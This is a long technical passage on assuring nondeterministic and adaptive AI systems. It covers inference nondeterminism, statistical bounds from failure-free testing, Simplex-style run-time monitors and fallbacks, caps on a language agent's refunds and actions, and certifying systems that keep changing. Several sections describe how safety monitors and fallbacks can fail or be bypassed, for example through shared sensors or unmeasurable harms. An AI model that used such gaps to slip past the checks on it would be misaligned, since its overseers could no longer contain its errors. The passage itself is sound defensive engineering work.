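The laboratory gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of the 1,000 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the engineers replaced the relevant operations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

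In a separate speed test, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of about 34%.

Batching changes a model's choice of token only when its top two candidates nearly tie. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Over 32,640 steps, batching changed 62 choices, or 0.19%, and in every case the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. With 32-bit arithmetic, no choices changed. If each step independently carried a 0.19% risk, a 500-token answer would have a 61% chance of changing somewhere.

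In their tests, batching had no effect on the scores for texts of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the scores at more than half the steps. Someone who tested only the longer texts would have concluded that the system was repeatable. A laboratory that sends one request at a time could make the same mistake. Tests therefore need to run on the hardware that will be used in service, with realistic traffic.

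If engineers make the system repeatable, testers learn nothing from running the same input again, because they get the same answer. They have to vary the input, for example by rewording requests or changing the background noise in a recording, to learn how the system will behave in use.

### What a clean record shows

Now suppose that the tests go well and nothing fails. How much confidence that justifies depends on the number of trials. If the system fails each independent trial with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

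(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%.

This means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, a record with no failures would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%. The calculation describes how severe the test was and ignores everything else known about the system.

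For many decisions, the number of trials needed is manageable. If a provider will accept one missed reminder in 1,000, the care robot must give about 3,000 reminders without a miss. Fifty robots giving four reminders a day would complete these in 15 days. A single miss raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the provider would then need about 4,700 reminders in total.

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. If each hour is treated as a trial, engineers would need three billion hours without a catastrophe to show that a system meets it. That would take one aircraft about 342,000 years, or a thousand aircraft flying day and night 342 years. The software would have to stay the same throughout, because an update casts doubt on the evidence from earlier versions.

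In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that statistical testing cannot establish such reliability for software. They considered extrapolating from the rate at which failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs, but found that this would also take too much testing. They also considered running several independently written programs and letting them vote. Multiplying small failure rates gives an extremely small one only if the programs fail independently, and confirming independence at that level would take as much testing as the original claim. The same objection applies to the six image classifiers whose error rates multiply to less than one in a billion.

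Their argument is sound, but it only rules out proving such a claim by counting failures without examining how the system works inside. Regulators approve aircraft software largely on other evidence, such as examination of its design and logic. Learned components are harder to examine in that way, so assessors are likely to rely more on testing in the cases where it is weakest.

### What simulation can add

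Simulation saves time by skipping the uneventful hours. Suppose another driver pulls out dangerously once in 100,000 miles, and a driverless car should crash in at most one of 1,000 such encounters. That limit equals one crash in 100 million miles, and testers would have to drive 300 million miles on the road without a crash to support it. In a simulator, they can stage the encounter directly. 3,000 varied runs without a crash support the limit of one crash in 1,000 encounters, and multiplying that by the frequency of the encounter gives the same limit per mile.

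Importance sampling is a more general form of this technique. Testers make dangerous conditions more common than in reality, then give each simulated failure less weight to compensate. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically require validated simulation models or other detailed information.

The calculation above assumes that the frequency of the encounter is accurate, that simulated drivers behave like real ones, and that the camera images are realistic enough to cause the same mistakes. It also covers only one type of crash. If testers never think of a mattress falling from a lorry, no number of runs of other scenarios will show how the car responds to it. The National Research Council compared the situation with aircraft design, where engineers check computer models against wind tunnel tests and wind tunnel tests against flights. Some real driving is therefore still needed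 to check the simulator and discover what it lacks.

### What prior evidence can add

Assessors usually know something about a system before testing starts, and Bayesian methods let them combine that knowledge with the test results. They express their initial beliefs about the failure rate as probabilities and update them as evidence comes in. But specifying these beliefs in full requires many details that nobody can justify, and when failures are rare, those details can determine the conclusion.

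Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to driverless cars, the assessor states only a probability θ that the car already meets an ambitious engineering goal, a failure rate of at most ε. (The method also takes a floor below which no car's failure rate could fall.) It then finds the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. If no failures occur, the worst case is that a good car only just meets the goal and a bad car only just exceeds the acceptable rate *b*, because such a bad car is the hardest to expose by testing. After *n* miles without a failure, the confidence that the car is acceptable is at least

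θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

In the example, the acceptable rate is that of American drivers in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is a rate a hundred times lower. Under the 3/*n* rule, a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is acceptable. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is acceptable, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

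The saving is less impressive than it looks because the assessor starts with most of the confidence and has to justify it. Going from 90% to 95% confidence means moving from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 19 to 1, so 69 million miles of driving only about doubles the odds. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that avoids machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods, together with the past record of similar systems. That is plausible for a mechanism that stops a car, but 90% confidence that a new vision system is a hundred times safer than a person would be much harder to defend.

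Even with a strong prior, demonstrating the aviation target takes an impractical amount of testing. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence in a goal a hundred times stricter than one failure in a billion hours, the formula still requires about 750 million hours without a failure. Testing under these assumptions can never support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor gave no grounds for believing one. The method also requires much more evidence once failures occur. Showing that cars are 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths takes about 5 billion miles under a classical calculation, but 79 billion under the conservative one, even with the strong prior.

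The method's main benefit is that it makes an assessor's assumptions explicit. A reviewer can ask where the 90% came from and see how the conclusion changes if the figure is only 50%.

### When failures come in clusters

All of these calculations assume that the result of one trial does not help predict the result of the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, collect reasons why this is often false. A car that enters fog may make one mistake after another until it leaves. An error can corrupt a program's memory and cause more errors. An aircraft in worsening weather faces increasingly difficult conditions.

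They model this with a second probability, the chance that a trial fails if the one before it failed. When trials are independent, it equals the ordinary failure rate. When failures cluster, it is higher, and a clean record is much easier to get by luck. Suppose a system fails one trial in 1,000 on average, but after each failure has a 90% chance of failing again. Its failures come in bursts of about ten, and a burst begins about once in 10,000 trials. If the failures were independent, the system would have a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. With the bursts, it has a 74% chance. After a clean test, the tester would report the same upper limit of one in 1,000 in both cases, although the result is much weaker evidence when failures cluster.

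Salako and Zhao find that, if trials may not be independent, a perfect record sometimes gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. A long run of successes may mean that the system is reliable, or that the trials were so similar that each success made the next likely. Isolated failures followed by recovery count against the second explanation. They also find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence may become less confident as favourable results accumulate, which would make the testing futile. However, they conclude that assuming independence is sometimes conservative, so the assumption needs checking in each case.

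Clustering also limits how much evidence a large fleet provides. If 1,000 identical cars drive through the same city on the same sunny afternoon, they cover many miles but face few different challenges, and they all share any fault in the design. Pan and colleagues report that AI agents built on the same model also often fail together, so multiplying their failure rates is misleading. Testers can reduce the problem by spreading trials over different days, places and users, and by counting a burst of related trials as one. Three hundred trials that consist of 30 situations repeated ten times may support an upper limit on the failure rate nearer 10% than 1%.

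### Testing the person and the machine together

Repeated trials of the machine alone leave out the person who takes over from it. The National Research Council proposed testing the two together by combining real and simulated parts, including human operators, and studying disruptions such as the loss of satellite navigation, a control link or a sensor. Its concern about autopilots that suddenly disengage suggests that a transfer of control should be a separate test case. The trial would begin before the transfer and end when someone is safely in control, and testers would judge the combined outcome.

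Ordinary operation produces few transfers of control to study. If a car passes control to its driver once in 10,000 miles, a test of a million miles contains only 100 transfers. Even if all of them go well, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Testers need to cause transfers on purpose, including difficult ones.

Testers can use the authority table to find awkward cases. The care robot may call an ambulance if the person doesn't answer within 30 seconds of a suspected fall, and the person may cancel the call. Testers could stage the following cases with actors, without injuring anyone.

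| Test case | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|
| The person does not answer | The robot waits much longer than 30 seconds or never calls |
| The person answers just as the robot starts to call | Both believe that the other is dealing with the emergency |
| The person says "I'm fine" but cannot get up | The robot treats the matter as closed and nobody checks |
| The person cancels the call by mistake | The person cannot easily start it again |
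| The telephone connection fails during the call | The robot reports that help is on its way |

Several of these cases would pass if testers examined each part separately. The robot may ask its question clearly and the person may answer sincerely, yet the combination can still leave someone on the floor. Testers also need to repeat each case with different voices, rooms and delays, because both the robot and the person vary.

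Test results are harder to analyze statistically when people are involved. Thirty transfers by each of ten volunteers are not 300 independent trials, since one person's habits affect all thirty. Volunteers also learn from practice, and they expect something to happen, whereas a real operator may have gone a month without incident. It is better to test many people, with only a few transfers each, at unpredictable times during long periods of ordinary work.

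Simulated people can replace real ones in some tests. The customers in τ-bench are simulated, which makes it easy to repeat a conversation five times or to change how the customer speaks. A simulated operator could answer late, answer wrongly or not answer at all, just as Rabanser and colleagues made tools time out. Such tests show how the machine responds to a given human error, but measuring how often people make that error requires observing real people.

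Waymo's school-bus case shows that some of these tests can be simple. A tester could place a simulated bus with flashing lights in front of the car, return a false "No" from the remote agent, and see whether that one wrong answer is enough to send the car past the bus. The tester would not have to wait for an agent to make the mistake on a real street.

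## Limiting what the machine can do while it runs

A car that has passed every simulated school-bus test can still make a mistake on a real street. To guard against this, engineers can add a simpler system that checks the machine's actions as it runs and intervenes before they cause harm. This approach, called run-time assurance, suits adaptive and non-deterministic systems because engineers only have to check what the machine's decisions would lead to, not predict how it will reach them.

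### A complex controller with a simple backup

The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. Its main controller performs well, but nobody has verified it, often because it is a neural network. Its fallback controller is simple enough to verify and may do little more than stop the machine. A run-time monitor switches control between the two.

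The monitor has to act before the machine breaks a safety rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. The paper therefore distinguishes states that satisfy the safety rules now from a smaller "safe set" in which a controller can keep satisfying them.

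Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, write the switching rule as follows, with the symbols simplified here:

*u* = *u*ₘ if *x*₁ ∈ *S*; otherwise *u* = *u*_f

Here *u* is the action the machine takes, *u*ₘ is the main controller's proposed action and *u*_f is the fallback's action. *x*₁ is the predicted state after one more cycle under the main controller, and *S* is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The monitor leaves the main controller running only if the fallback could still keep the machine safe after one more cycle.

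If the machine starts inside *S*, this rule keeps it there. In each cycle, either the monitor has confirmed that the main controller's action will keep the machine in *S*, or the fallback acts and keeps it there. This holds however the main controller chooses its actions, so it also applies to a controller that learns or draws random numbers.

### Working out when to brake

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback is to brake at 6 m/s². The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 900/12 = 75 m. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car covers another 6 m before it starts to slow. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car covers 3 m between checks.

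The monitor must therefore act when the obstacle is 84 m away. If it found the obstacle at 83 m and waited for the next check, the car would be 80 m away, which is too close because the fallback needs 81 m.

This calculation assumes that the main controller holds its speed for the extra cycle. If it might accelerate at 3 m/s², the threshold rises to about 85.6 m. Overestimating how hard the car can brake matters far more. On a wet road that limits braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 150 m to stop and the threshold is 159 m. A monitor that still used the dry-road figures could start braking 75 m from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 21 m/s. Engineers therefore have to verify the monitor's assumptions about the vehicle and the road as well as its code.

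For a simple machine, engineers can work out the safe set in advance and store it as a formula. For a more complex one, the monitor can simulate the fallback's manoeuvre during every cycle and check that it ends in a safe state, such as a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation works better in changing surroundings, but its predictions can be less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

### Switching controllers or filtering actions

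A monitor that switches controllers discards the main controller's action entirely. An action filter instead changes the action as little as possible. Dunlap and colleagues express this as an optimisation: choose the action *u* that minimises ‖*u*ₘ − *u*‖², subject to

d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0

Here *h* is the safety margin, and the function α sets how fast it may shrink. The permitted rate falls to zero as the margin does.

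In the braking example, let the margin *h* be the gap to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, ignoring delays, and suppose the filter allows the margin to shrink each second by no more than its current size. When the car is moving at 30 m/s and is 105 m from the obstacle, the margin is 30 m. Holding that speed shrinks the margin by 30 m per second, which is the limit, so the car may keep its speed but not accelerate. If the car is still moving at 30 m/s with 90 m left, the filter requires it to brake at 3 m/s² or harder, and at 75 m it requires the full 6 m/s². A switch would not intervene until 75 m and would then brake fully.

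The filter gives passengers a smoother ride, but it intervenes earlier and requires more computation. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that for some machines the optimisation may not finish within the control cycle, or may have no solution when constraints conflict. Hobbs and colleagues say filters eliminate abrupt changes in the output, but Jäger and colleagues warn that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraints on and off repeatedly. Engineers therefore need to test a filter with realistic sensor noise before relying on it for smooth output.

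Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches. This can go wrong when both controllers have sensible but different plans. If one steers left around a post and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the machine straight into the post.

Switching is often better when engineers can verify one simple manoeuvre and the machine can tolerate an abrupt change. Filtering is more attractive when small corrections are common and engineers have an accurate model of the machine.

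### Needless switches and rapid switching

A cautious monitor sometimes takes control when the main controller would have stayed safe. These switches interrupt the machine's work, and operators may respond by disabling the monitor. During the development of a collision-avoidance system for fighter aircraft, one pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Smaller safety buffers prevent some false activations but leave less room for errors in the monitor's predictions.

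Control can also pass rapidly back and forth. Suppose the fallback slows a car until it passes the safety check, and the monitor then returns control to a main controller that accelerates towards the same obstacle. The car will speed up and brake repeatedly. Adhikary and Dey (2026) note in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that switching between controllers can itself make a system unstable. They also criticise existing fallback designs for guaranteeing eventual recovery without setting a deadline, and propose controllers that must recover within a set time.

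Engineers can prevent rapid switching by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. They can also set a minimum dwell time, during which the fallback stays in control even if the danger seems to have passed. The main controller should have no minimum dwell time, because the monitor must always be able to interrupt it. A fixed dwell time can keep the fallback in control longer than necessary, so Jäger and colleagues instead return control to the main controller once the machine is well inside the safe region.

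After a serious fault, the fallback may need to keep control until someone has investigated. Dunlap and colleagues propose a series of plans for spacecraft. Plan B corrects the main controller briefly and often, while Plan C switches to the fallback and keeps it in control until a specified condition is met. Plan D is an emergency mode that is meant only to prevent the loss of the spacecraft.

### A pendulum, two robots and a fighter aircraft

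Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex system for a pendulum that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. A small neural network was the main controller, and a conventional controller was the fallback. A monitor calculated an instability index that was 0 when the pendulum was balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback should be able to recover. The fallback took over when the index reached 1 and returned control when it fell to 0.1. The monitor also checked whether the network's commands arrived on time.

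In the test shown, a push sent the pendulum towards instability while the network was in control, and the fallback recovered it. The team left out the one-cycle prediction because computing time was limited, and relied on a cautious estimate of the recoverable region. They saw no failures from leaving it out, but acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires the prediction.

The team also tested a wheeled rover in a corridor about 20 metres long. The monitor used a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, to divide the space around the rover into three zones. The fallback limited the rover to 1.5 m/s for obstacles in the outer zone and 1 m/s for those in the middle zone, and stopped it for those in the inner zone. A person had to acknowledge each stop before the network could drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered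 a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the fallback slowed the rover enough for it to finish the course without a collision. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but a few runs can't establish a low failure rate.

Jäger and colleagues tested the switching rule more severely on a robot designed for urban deliveries. The robot had to stay within one metre of its path while the researchers reversed the main controller's steering. In 4,000 idealised simulations, predicting one 0.05-second cycle ahead kept the robot within the limit every time. On the physical robot, the same rule failed in all nine combinations of fallback and track, and in the worst case the robot strayed more than 11 metres.

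The difference arose because the real robot did not move exactly as the model predicted. Looking ahead 10 cycles worked in seven of the nine combinations. Looking ahead 15 cycles, or 0.75 seconds, worked in all nine and kept the robot within 0.7 metres of the path. The longer prediction made the monitor switch earlier, which left room for errors in the model. The one-cycle rule is sound in principle, but engineers have to find out how much extra margin the physical machine needs.

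The team then used a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. With predictions 12 cycles ahead, the robot stayed within about 0.41 metres of its path in three runs on an urban track. It needed about one brief intervention per run, so these runs tested the monitor much less than the deliberate faults had.

Run-time assurance has also worked in flight. Hobbs and colleagues describe how, in May 2016, an automatic system recovered a diving F-16 less than 3,000 feet above the ground after its student pilot lost consciousness. But the main controller was a person, so the recovery does not show how well such a system would contain a neural network, which may fail in less familiar ways.

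### Checking what the machine perceives

The braking calculation depends on the monitor having the obstacle's position. If the monitor relies on the car's vision system and that system misses a parked lorry, the monitor has no distance to check. An earlier design called Perception Simplex addresses this by adding a simple LiDAR-based obstacle detector that does not use machine learning. Engineers can prove that the detector will detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and algorithm. This limit determines how fast the car can travel and still stop in time.

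The detector can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may brake for an object beside its path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the monitor use the neural network's lane boundaries. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane.

In a driving simulator, they made the main system ignore an obstacle and ran each design ten times in each situation. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unprotected system crashed every time, while both protected designs stopped without a collision. When it was in the neighbouring lane, no design crashed, but Perception Simplex completed the route in only 10% of runs because it braked unnecessarily. Adding lane information raised this to 70%.

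Bansal and colleagues analysed when a safety monitor can use unverified information without losing its protection against missed obstacles. They prove that it keeps this protection if the information comes from a function that neither feeds the main obstacle detector nor depends on it. If the main detector also uses the information, an error in it can affect both systems, and the guarantee no longer holds.

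The guarantee covers a missed obstacle when the lane information is correct. Suppose the system misses an obstacle and the lane information is also wrong. Let *f*₁ be the chance that the lane error alone causes a failure, *f*₂ the chance that an uncorrected missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane error causes the monitor to err. The overall chance of failure is *f*₁ with Perception Simplex and *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with the new design. With invented values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, that chance is 10% with Perception Simplex, about 51% with the new design and 91% with no protection.

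Both errors could well occur together, because the simulated car's lane and obstacle detectors are parts of one neural network and use the same camera and LiDAR data. The results support the design only under the paper's assumptions of correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles.

### Can limits make an unpredictable component trustworthy?

Hobbs and colleagues argue that a verified run-time assurance system keeps the whole machine safe whatever the main controller does. Engineers could then replace the main controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. This would be a large advantage for a system that learns, because earlier evidence about the monitor and fallback would still apply after the main controller changes.

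The quality of the main controller still matters because no real fallback is perfect. Suppose a fallback fails once in 1,000 activations. If it activates once every 100 hours, the system will fail about once every 100,000 hours. If an update to the main controller causes the fallback to activate every hour, the system will fail about once every 1,000 hours, even though the monitor and fallback have not changed. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. Operators should therefore record how often the fallback activates and investigate any increase.

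The argument that the machine stays in the safe set is valid, but it depends on accurate measurements, a fallback that can reach safety and a definition of harm that the monitor can check, any of which can be missing.

### Shared sensors

If the main controller and the monitor use the same faulty sensor, they can make the same mistake. Nesti and colleagues kept camera data out of the rover's safety monitor, but the rover's neural network steered using the same LiDAR distances that the monitor checked. If the LiDAR had shown an open corridor where there was a wall, both would have treated the way as clear, and a working fallback might never have received control.

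Independent sensors are a good way to detect sensor faults. Radar can check LiDAR readings, and a separate motion sensor can reveal that a wheel sensor has failed. The monitor can also check for missing signals or impossible readings, such as an obstacle that appears to move 50 metres between checks, and trigger the fallback when it finds them. Different sensors may still fail together if they share a power supply or mud covers them both, so testers need to reproduce these simultaneous failures.

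A second sensor also has to measure what the decision depends on. Lidar could have confirmed that Waymo's car had room to pass the school bus in Austin, but it would not have detected the bus's flashing red lights.

### No safe place to stop

A fallback must bring the machine to a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles can stop, while an aeroplane that can't hover may have to fly in circles. Dunlap and colleagues use "parking orbits" that keep one spacecraft safely away from another without using fuel. A circling aeroplane uses fuel, so its fallback is only temporary. Some designs use a person as the fallback, which works only if that person can take over in time.

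Stopping isn't always safe for a car either. It may stop on a railway crossing or in the path of an oncoming car. The 84-metre rule prevents a collision with a stationary obstacle, but no stopping distance is long enough if the other car keeps coming. If a lorry pulls out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s, the car has no time to stop. It is already outside the safe set for braking, so the monitor's guarantee does not apply.

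Designers can reduce this risk by limiting where and how fast the machine may operate, so that it always has a safe option. They can also give it several fallbacks, such as braking, changing lanes or pulling onto the shoulder. If none of these is safe in an important situation, better monitoring can't solve the problem, and the machine should not have authority to enter it.

### Harms without a measurable boundary

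A monitor can check a distance against a fixed limit such as 84 metres, but many failures have no such limit. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied simulated cars whose high-level commands made them miss checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run out of fuel, all of which can happen without a collision. A Simplex monitor that checked only physical safety detected none of the faults, and the cars completed 44% of their missions, the same as with no monitor.

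The researchers then added a monitor that predicted whether a command would break a mission rule. This raised the success rate to 73% over 108 runs. The monitor detected only 59% of the faults, even though the researchers had written the rules in advance and the simulator could measure whether a car had broken them.

Language tasks are even harder to check. An airline can check whether a refund exceeds a limit or whether an agent has verified the customer's identity, but it has no comparable formula for detecting a misleading explanation or bad advice. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using language models and other large general-purpose models as assistants in physical systems such as vehicles, with other components independently checking their outputs wherever engineers can formally specify what is correct.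 Where they can't, a second language model could review the output and might catch many mistakes, but it would also be unverified, so the system would no longer have the verified limits that the Simplex argument depends on.

Engineers can limit the actions a language-based agent can take. An airline might let its agent read only the current customer's booking and issue refunds of up to $50, while requiring an employee to approve larger ones. A simple program outside the language model could enforce these limits even when the agent's reasoning is wrong. The program would also need to cap total refunds, because 1,000 mistaken refunds of $50 would cost $50,000.

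Limiting each agent separately may not keep the whole system safe. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes telephone networks in which one program increases capacity while another saves energy. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they can make the service worse. A decision can also stop being acceptable if the situation changes after a program approves it. If two airline agents can both compensate a customer for the same cancelled flight, the monitor should check their combined actions just before either agent pays.

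Making an agent's actions reversible limits the damage when a check misses something. An agent can save a draft before sending it, move a file to a recovery folder instead of deleting it, or reserve a seat without taking payment. Someone must have enough time to notice a mistake before the action becomes final, and the agent must not have permission to remove the recovery copy. Some actions can't be undone, such as revealing a customer's medical information to a stranger. The agent should not be allowed to take these actions alone unless the system can check the relevant condition, such as whether the recipient is entitled to the information.

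## Approving a system that keeps changing

A verified monitor can stay the same for years while the system it guards changes every week. Most other evidence goes out of date sooner, because test results apply only to the version tested. Suppose a provider tests its care robot 3,000 times without a missed reminder. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the provider instead releases a new version every week for 30 weeks and tests each one 100 times without a failure, the total number of tests is the same, but the limit for each version, based on its own tests alone, is about 3%.

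The combined record still supports a claim about the average failure rate of the 30 versions. If version *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ on each trial, the chance of no failures in all 3,000 trials is about exp(−100 Σ*p*ᵢ). Setting that to 5% gives Σ*p*ᵢ ≈ 0.03, or an average of 0.1% per version. But the record can't rule out that 29 versions were perfect and one failed 3% of the time, and it provides no evidence about version 31.

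Testing every version in 3,000 trials would help, but frequent releases give bad versions more chances to pass by luck. A version that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 without a failure. If a developer submitted 52 such versions in a year, there would be a 93% chance that at least one passed. To keep the risk for the whole year at 5%, the approver could divide it equally among the 52 tests. Each version would then need to complete about 6,950 trials without a failure.

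*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) addresses a related problem in statistics, in which an AI analyst judges one study after another while its own decision procedure keeps changing. The analyst can pass a study to a human expert. The paper's guarantee limits how often the analyst wrongly takes a consequential step, such as declaring a test drug equivalent to the original. It does not limit how often the analyst wrongly declines to act, so it is narrower than a guarantee of general safety.

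### When old evidence still counts

Repeating the whole approval process after every small change would be wasteful. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting each change and retesting the parts it affects, but it can be hard to tell which parts those are. If the care robot's pill lock shares no code or data with its speech software, the lock's test results still hold after the speech software is updated. But retraining a neural network can alter every number in it, and a change that helps the robot understand one accent may make it worse at understanding another.

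A developer who wants to reuse old results should therefore identify exactly what changed and show that the change can't reach the behaviour those results cover. The operating conditions and the definition of failure must also be the same as before. When the developer can't isolate the change, a direct comparison of the two versions can recover some of the old evidence, because

P(new fails) ≤ P(old fails) + P(new fails where old succeeds)

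Suppose the old version completed 3,000 trials without a failure, which limits its failure rate to 0.1% with 95% confidence. The developer then replays 10,000 recorded cases through both versions and finds none in which only the new one fails. That limits the rate of such cases to 0.03%, also with 95% confidence. The new version's failure rate is therefore at most 0.13%, the sum of the two limits, with at least 90% confidence. Reviewers only have to examine the cases where the versions disagree, which may be a few dozen.

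When a system is non-deterministic, testers should first run the old version twice and compare the results, because the same software will sometimes give different answers. Replaying recorded cases is also a weak test when the system's actions change what happens next. For example, a recorded conversation with an airline customer doesn't include answers to questions the old agent never asked.

### Four policies for change

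An approver can respond to change in four main ways.

| Policy | What the approver accepts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the system | One version | Known faults remain, and the world may change around the system |
| Release tested versions | Each version separately | Every improvement waits for testing |
| Permit changes within agreed limits | A range of changes and a method for testing them | More work before approval, and unplanned improvements need a new one |
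| Allow continuous learning under monitoring | The learning process, the monitor and the fallback | Harm can occur before anyone detects a bad change |

The third policy works best when the limits are narrow enough to test in full. The care robot may learn the best time for a reminder, but only within 30 minutes of the set time. Its provider can cover every version the robot could turn into by testing the earliest time, the latest and several in between. Nobody can do that for a network with millions of adjustable numbers, so the limits must instead restrict its outputs or set the performance each new version must reach before release.

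One machine can combine several policies. The care robot could learn reminder times by itself while its fall detector changes only through tested releases. Continuous learning is easiest to justify for decisions like the reminder time, where mistakes are minor, reversible and quickly noticed. It is harder to justify for fall detection, because a missed fall can do serious, irreversible harm before anyone notices.

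### Learned and learning AI in aviation

The FAA makes the same division in its roadmap for AI safety. "Learned AI" acquires its abilities during development and stays fixed in service. "Learning AI" keeps changing while it operates. Designers may retrain a learned system on data from flights, but each new version must go through safety assurance, and the time this takes limits how often they can release updates.

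The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of a learning AI system, so any assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. It suggests these systems may need new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or recurrent certification, but calls methods for assuring them "a lower priority". In July 2024, it expected work on these methods to stay at the earliest stage of research for more than three years. It thought shared methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

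The roadmap describes learned systems as "fixed and deterministic", but these are separate properties. A frozen language model that samples its outputs at random would count as learned, yet testers would still need to run each test many times.

The FAA's caution is reasonable, but the need for an alternative has been recognized since at least 2014, when the National Research Council called for ways to retest non-deterministic systems continuously after certification. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

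### The X-15 and the F-15

Aircraft used adaptive control long before any of these documents were written. The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, climbed from dense air almost to a vacuum and returned within minutes. Its control surfaces had a strong effect in dense air and almost none at the top of the climb, so no single gain (how far the surfaces move to correct a given error) suited the whole flight. The third X-15 carried the MH-96, a Honeywell system that adjusted the gain automatically. It raised the gain until the aircraft began a small, rapid oscillation, and lowered it when the oscillation grew too large.

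On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams flew this aircraft to 266,000 feet. During the climb, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls and added to his workload. He then let the aircraft drift off its heading, probably because he misread a display that could show either roll or sideslip. The aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound and came out of it at around 118,000 feet, upside down and diving. The adaptive system then began to oscillate, which prevented it from lowering the pitch gain as the air thickened. The pitching grew more violent until the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

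Adaptation didn't start this chain of events, and the electrical fault, the display and the pilot's error all contributed. But the MH-96 failed when adaptation was most needed, in a state far from ordinary flight. The aircraft had completed 64 flights before that day. Even if all 64 had been independent trials of the same risk, they could only have shown that the risk was below about 5% per flight, and hardly any had tested recovery from a hypersonic spin.

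NASA later flew neural networks on a modified F-15. In the first stage, a network estimated the aircraft's aerodynamics. Because engineers had trained it beforehand, it would be learned AI in the FAA's terms. A later network learned in flight. It compared the aircraft's response with an ideal model's and added corrections to reduce the difference. These corrections were meant to help the pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft.

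To test this, the researchers used software to hold one of the F-15's two stabilators, the moving halves of its tailplane, at a fixed angle. Pilots then flew the F-15 in formation with another aircraft, both with and without the adaptation. NASA's John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the pitch response. It also produced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other.

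The flights showed that a network can adapt usefully in a real aircraft, but a better response on one axis doesn't guarantee that the aircraft handles better overall. The pilot was adapting at the same time as the network, so tests without a pilot could easily have missed the oscillation.

### What a change control plan contains

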